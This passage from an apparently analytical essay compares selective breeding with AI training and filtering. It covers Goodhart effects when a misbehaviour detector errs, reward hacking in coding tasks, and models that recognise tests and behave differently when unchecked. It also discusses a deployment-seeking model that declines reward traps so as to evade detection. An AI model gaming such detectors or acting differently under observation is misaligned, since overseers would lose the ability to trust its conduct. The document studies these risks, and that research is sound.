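Stricter selection helps at first, but eventually the developer is selecting for the detector's quirk. A check on a few hundred labelled outputs would probably miss the quirk. It has little effect on a mild filter, which depends on scores at the suspicious end of the scale. If one honest output in 1,000 got the most suspicious score possible, dropping the most suspicious 0.1% would remove almost only honest outputs, but dropping the most suspicious 10% would still work nearly as well as before.

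*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, when only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the kept outputs back to that of unselected outputs. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

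They also showed that a KL penalty, which Cundy and Gleave used to keep the model close to the starting model, doesn't remove the problem. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying very close to the starting model and performing no better than it.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. But the favourable result also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and they think this is probably false in practice. In their counterexample, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for middling outputs and is zero for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, so extreme selection gains nothing even though no distribution has a heavy tail.

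#### Uneven errors

In the terms of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection that becomes useless is weak Goodhart, and selection that becomes harmful is strong Goodhart. Harm can arise when errors are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple case for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers and so resembles keeping the top 1/n. Correct answers score higher on average (μc against μw), but the scores of wrong answers vary more (σw against σc). The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

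n* = exp[(μc − μw)² ÷ 2(σw − σc)²]

If the averages differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1, and about 3,000 when they are 1.25 and 1. So a small change in how unevenly the detector errs can determine whether a developer ever reaches the harmful range.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines selection when the true value has an upper limit. Stricter selection keeps helping when errors are independent and normal. The gains level off when the tail of the errors shrinks exponentially, and eventually vanish when the tail is heavy. Extreme selection can do worse than choosing at random when errors are normal but largest for bad outputs. In one simulated failure, the score's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

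Gui and colleagues also tested 65 pairings of a task with a real reward model, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. All six involved writing code, as do most of the reward-hacking experiments above. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and correctness was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Three others made results worse even when choosing between two.

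Such failures therefore seem rare at this strength of selection, though 32 answers can't show what stricter selection would do. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a statistic designed for the top of the scale. Tail weight alone isn't a sufficient guide either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where the error depends on the true value. In that case, the true value falls faster under selection when the error's tail is lighter.

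### Inheritance without chromosomes

Formulas for linkage apply only loosely to training, but the basic response to selection doesn't depend on chromosomes or mating. Houchmandzadeh obtains the same formula for asexual organisms, because the offspring's average trait depends only on the average inherited part of the selected parents' traits. Mating does affect how variation changes after selection.

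A more serious objection is that training and breeding get new variation in different ways. Mutations arise independently of whether they would be useful, so a breeder has to wait for a good one. Gradient descent calculates how every weight should change to improve performance and changes them all at once. It can therefore move a model towards a favoured behaviour even if none of the model's outputs has yet shown it.

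*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) weakens this contrast by showing that selection can turn undirected variation into directed change. The procedure it studies adds a small random number to every weight of a network. Changes that don't worsen performance are always kept, and the more a change worsens performance, the less likely it is to be kept. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, for very small mutations, the average path over many runs is the path of gradient descent. In simulations, the match also held for mutations of ordinary size.

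The proof covers a single network changing in small steps, not populations that exchange material. Training and breeding also differ greatly in efficiency, because in a network with a billion weights, a random change typically has only about 1/30,000 of its length in the most useful direction.

Random variation can nevertheless train large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned billion-parameter language models by scoring randomly altered copies, and they report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. This method is close to literal breeding, with whole models as the individuals. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a developer can score each copy on several answers jointly, because variation comes before selection. An output filter can't score a model's answers jointly in this way.

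#### What replaces genetic covariance

Gradient updates also change many behaviours together. A short calculation shows what takes the place of genetic covariance. Let A and B be two average behaviours of a model, and let g(A) and g(B) be their gradients, which list how fast each behaviour changes as each weight changes. A small step of size η that strengthens A moves the weights by η × g(A). To a first approximation, A changes by η × g(A)·g(A) and B by η × g(A)·g(B), where the dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. So

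change in B ÷ change in A = g(A)·g(B) ÷ g(A)·g(A)

In breeding, the same ratio is the genetic covariance of the two traits divided by the inherited variance of the first. Two behaviours of a model therefore change together if they depend on the same weights in the same way, even if they never appeared together in an output. This could explain why GPT-4.1 recommended harmful acts after training on harmless examples of gaming a grading rule.

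The correlation between scores and conduct across outputs differs from this overlap. The two may be related, since the initial correlations in Soubki and colleagues' experiment generally predicted the direction of later changes. But the gradients change as the weights do, and no theory predicts how fast.

### Sifting or shaping

On one view, training selects among behaviours the model already has, making some more common and others rarer. Best-of-n sampling does exactly this, because it can return only outputs that the original model already produces, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n, which limits how far selection can shift the outputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of score distributions, this limit protects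 best-of-n sampling from the most severe failures that heavy-tailed scores can cause under a KL penalty.

On the other view, training shapes the model by strengthening the computations that produced a behaviour, and those computations may do something else on another prompt. The perfect-labels experiment supports this view, since training on honest solutions could make hacking more common. The two views lead to similar forecasts for new prompts that resemble the old ones, but the forecasts diverge when the prompts change, which is also where a developer has the fewest labels.

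The behavioural selection model, a 2025 account of how training forms an AI's motivations, combines the two. Its units are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will gain influence, one asks how each would make the AI behave in training and how that behaviour would affect the pattern's influence.

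A model might produce clean outputs because it aims to do the task honestly, because it aims for whatever passes, or because it has a long-term goal that it can pursue only if developers deploy it. A misbehaviour filter can't favour one of these motivations over another where they lead to the same outputs. If the detector makes mistakes, a motivation that exploits them is fitter than honesty because it passes more often.

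Where the filter doesn't determine the outcome, the result depends on the starting point, much as a breeder who can't tell two kinds of animal apart has to accept whatever mixture the founding herd contained. For a model, the starting point includes habits from pretraining and how easily a network can represent each motivation. Proponents of the behavioural selection model expect these to matter a great deal. Many current models probably finish training without some hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

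#### The argument over dogs

Defenders of selective breeding as an analogy for training most often cite dogs, because people chose both the conditions and the criterion for breeding them, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. They argue that training might do even better. A breeder changes genes, which only set up a brain that then learns for itself, whereas gradient descent adjusts the computations that produce the behaviour. Language models can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which a dog's genome doesn't encode.

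Critics of evolutionary analogies argue that learning within a brain resembles training more closely than breeding does, and that anyone who knows some facts about deep learning should reason from those instead. Defenders answer that a brain's basic rewards are fixed, while breeders and developers can choose what to reward.

The critics are right that the analogy with breeding can't settle how a network generalises. The defenders are also right that a training update acts directly on the computations behind an output, but this is less reassuring than they suggest, because when the detector passes a disguised cheat, the update acts directly on the wrong computations.

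### Models that recognise the test

A language model may infer from a prompt, or from documents about its own training, that a detector will score its output, and may behave differently as a result. A cow, by contrast, can't learn what the milk recorder measures and change her yield on recording days.

Breeders treat a genetic correlation as a property of a population in a given environment. It can change as gene variants spread, but it doesn't depend on what the animals know. If a model behaves differently when it expects a check, there are two correlations, one for outputs it expects someone to check and one for the rest. The filter reveals only the first. The second could be much lower, or negative, and it could change abruptly when the model gets new information, without any selection. A fixed correlation then has no clear meaning, even within one round of selection.

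Falconer treated a trait measured in two environments as two correlated traits, and a developer could treat checked and unchecked conduct the same way. The algebra is sound, but a breeder can weigh a pig on an ordinary farm, whereas any attempt by a developer to observe unchecked conduct is itself a check, which a capable model may notice.

Developers can set traps, such as a credible offer of high reward for a harmful act. A model that seeks reward would accept and reveal itself, while one that seeks to be deployed would decline. Repeatedly discarding the models that accept could therefore favour those that seek deployment, which are harder to detect. Breeding theory has no estimate of the size of this effect because it has no term for what the selected individual believes.

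### One equation for selection and learning

The best defence of the comparison comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, who derives natural selection and most common training algorithms from a single form of that equation. The derivation starts from the selection term, Cov(w, θ), where θ is a trait or a network weight and w is relative fitness. If f is the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against θ, the covariance equals f × Var(θ). With many traits, the variance becomes a table M of variances and covariances. The transmission term becomes a bias b, and ξ stands for random noise:

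Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Frank calls f the force and M the metric, because M determines how far a given force moves each trait. In breeding, M contains the population's covariances. In simple gradient descent, f is the gradient of performance and M is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also rescales the steps using past gradients and adds momentum, which belongs in b.

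If a population has no variation in some direction, the matching entries of M are zero and selection can't move the population that way, however strong it is. The designer of an algorithm can avoid this problem by choosing M. Some evolution strategies are designed to maintain variation that strong selection would have used up in an animal population. Much of the breeder's accounting still applies to networks because, as the derivation shows, the split between selection and transmission doesn't depend on genes.

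Frank's law, like the Price equation, doesn't provide a forecast by itself. A developer can't use it to work out what M is, whether M will hold steady for ten rounds, or how a change in weights will affect conduct. The effect on conduct is hard to predict because θ in a network is a list of weights, while a detector scores outputs. Breeders got usable predictions by adding measurements from real populations, and developers would have to do the same.

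### Which predictions need genetics

Some of the earlier predictions require only means, variances and covariances, provided that the covariances describe what training passes on. The others also require facts about how genes behave.

| Prediction | Group | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data don't guarantee an equally clean model | Covariance | None |
| The score predicts conduct less well among outputs that passed | Covariance | Normal distributions, for the exact figures |
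| Selection for task reward can outweigh a small penalty | Covariance | A linear response |
| Filtering achieves less in deployment than in training | Covariance | The score is related to deployed conduct only through conduct in training |
| Dropping the worst 10% lowers misbehaviour from 1% to 0.85% | Covariance | Normal distributions, and outputs that spread out again after training |
| The Bulmer effect alone can't push accuracy from 0.6 to below 0.47 | Genetics | Reshuffling halves associations in each generation |
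| A marker loses a constant share of its association in each generation | Genetics | A constant rate of recombination |
| Halving a hidden fault from 1% takes 100 generations | Genetics | Gene variants pair at random |
| The total response is at most about 2Ne times the first generation's response | Genetics | Chance removes separate variants |
| Variants that improve both score and conduct run out before the trade-offs do | Genetics | Separate variants spread at rates set by their effects |

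A prediction in the genetics group can still be right about the direction of change. Habits that improve both score and conduct may well spread first in a model too, but the gene equations can't predict the round in which trade-offs would start to dominate.
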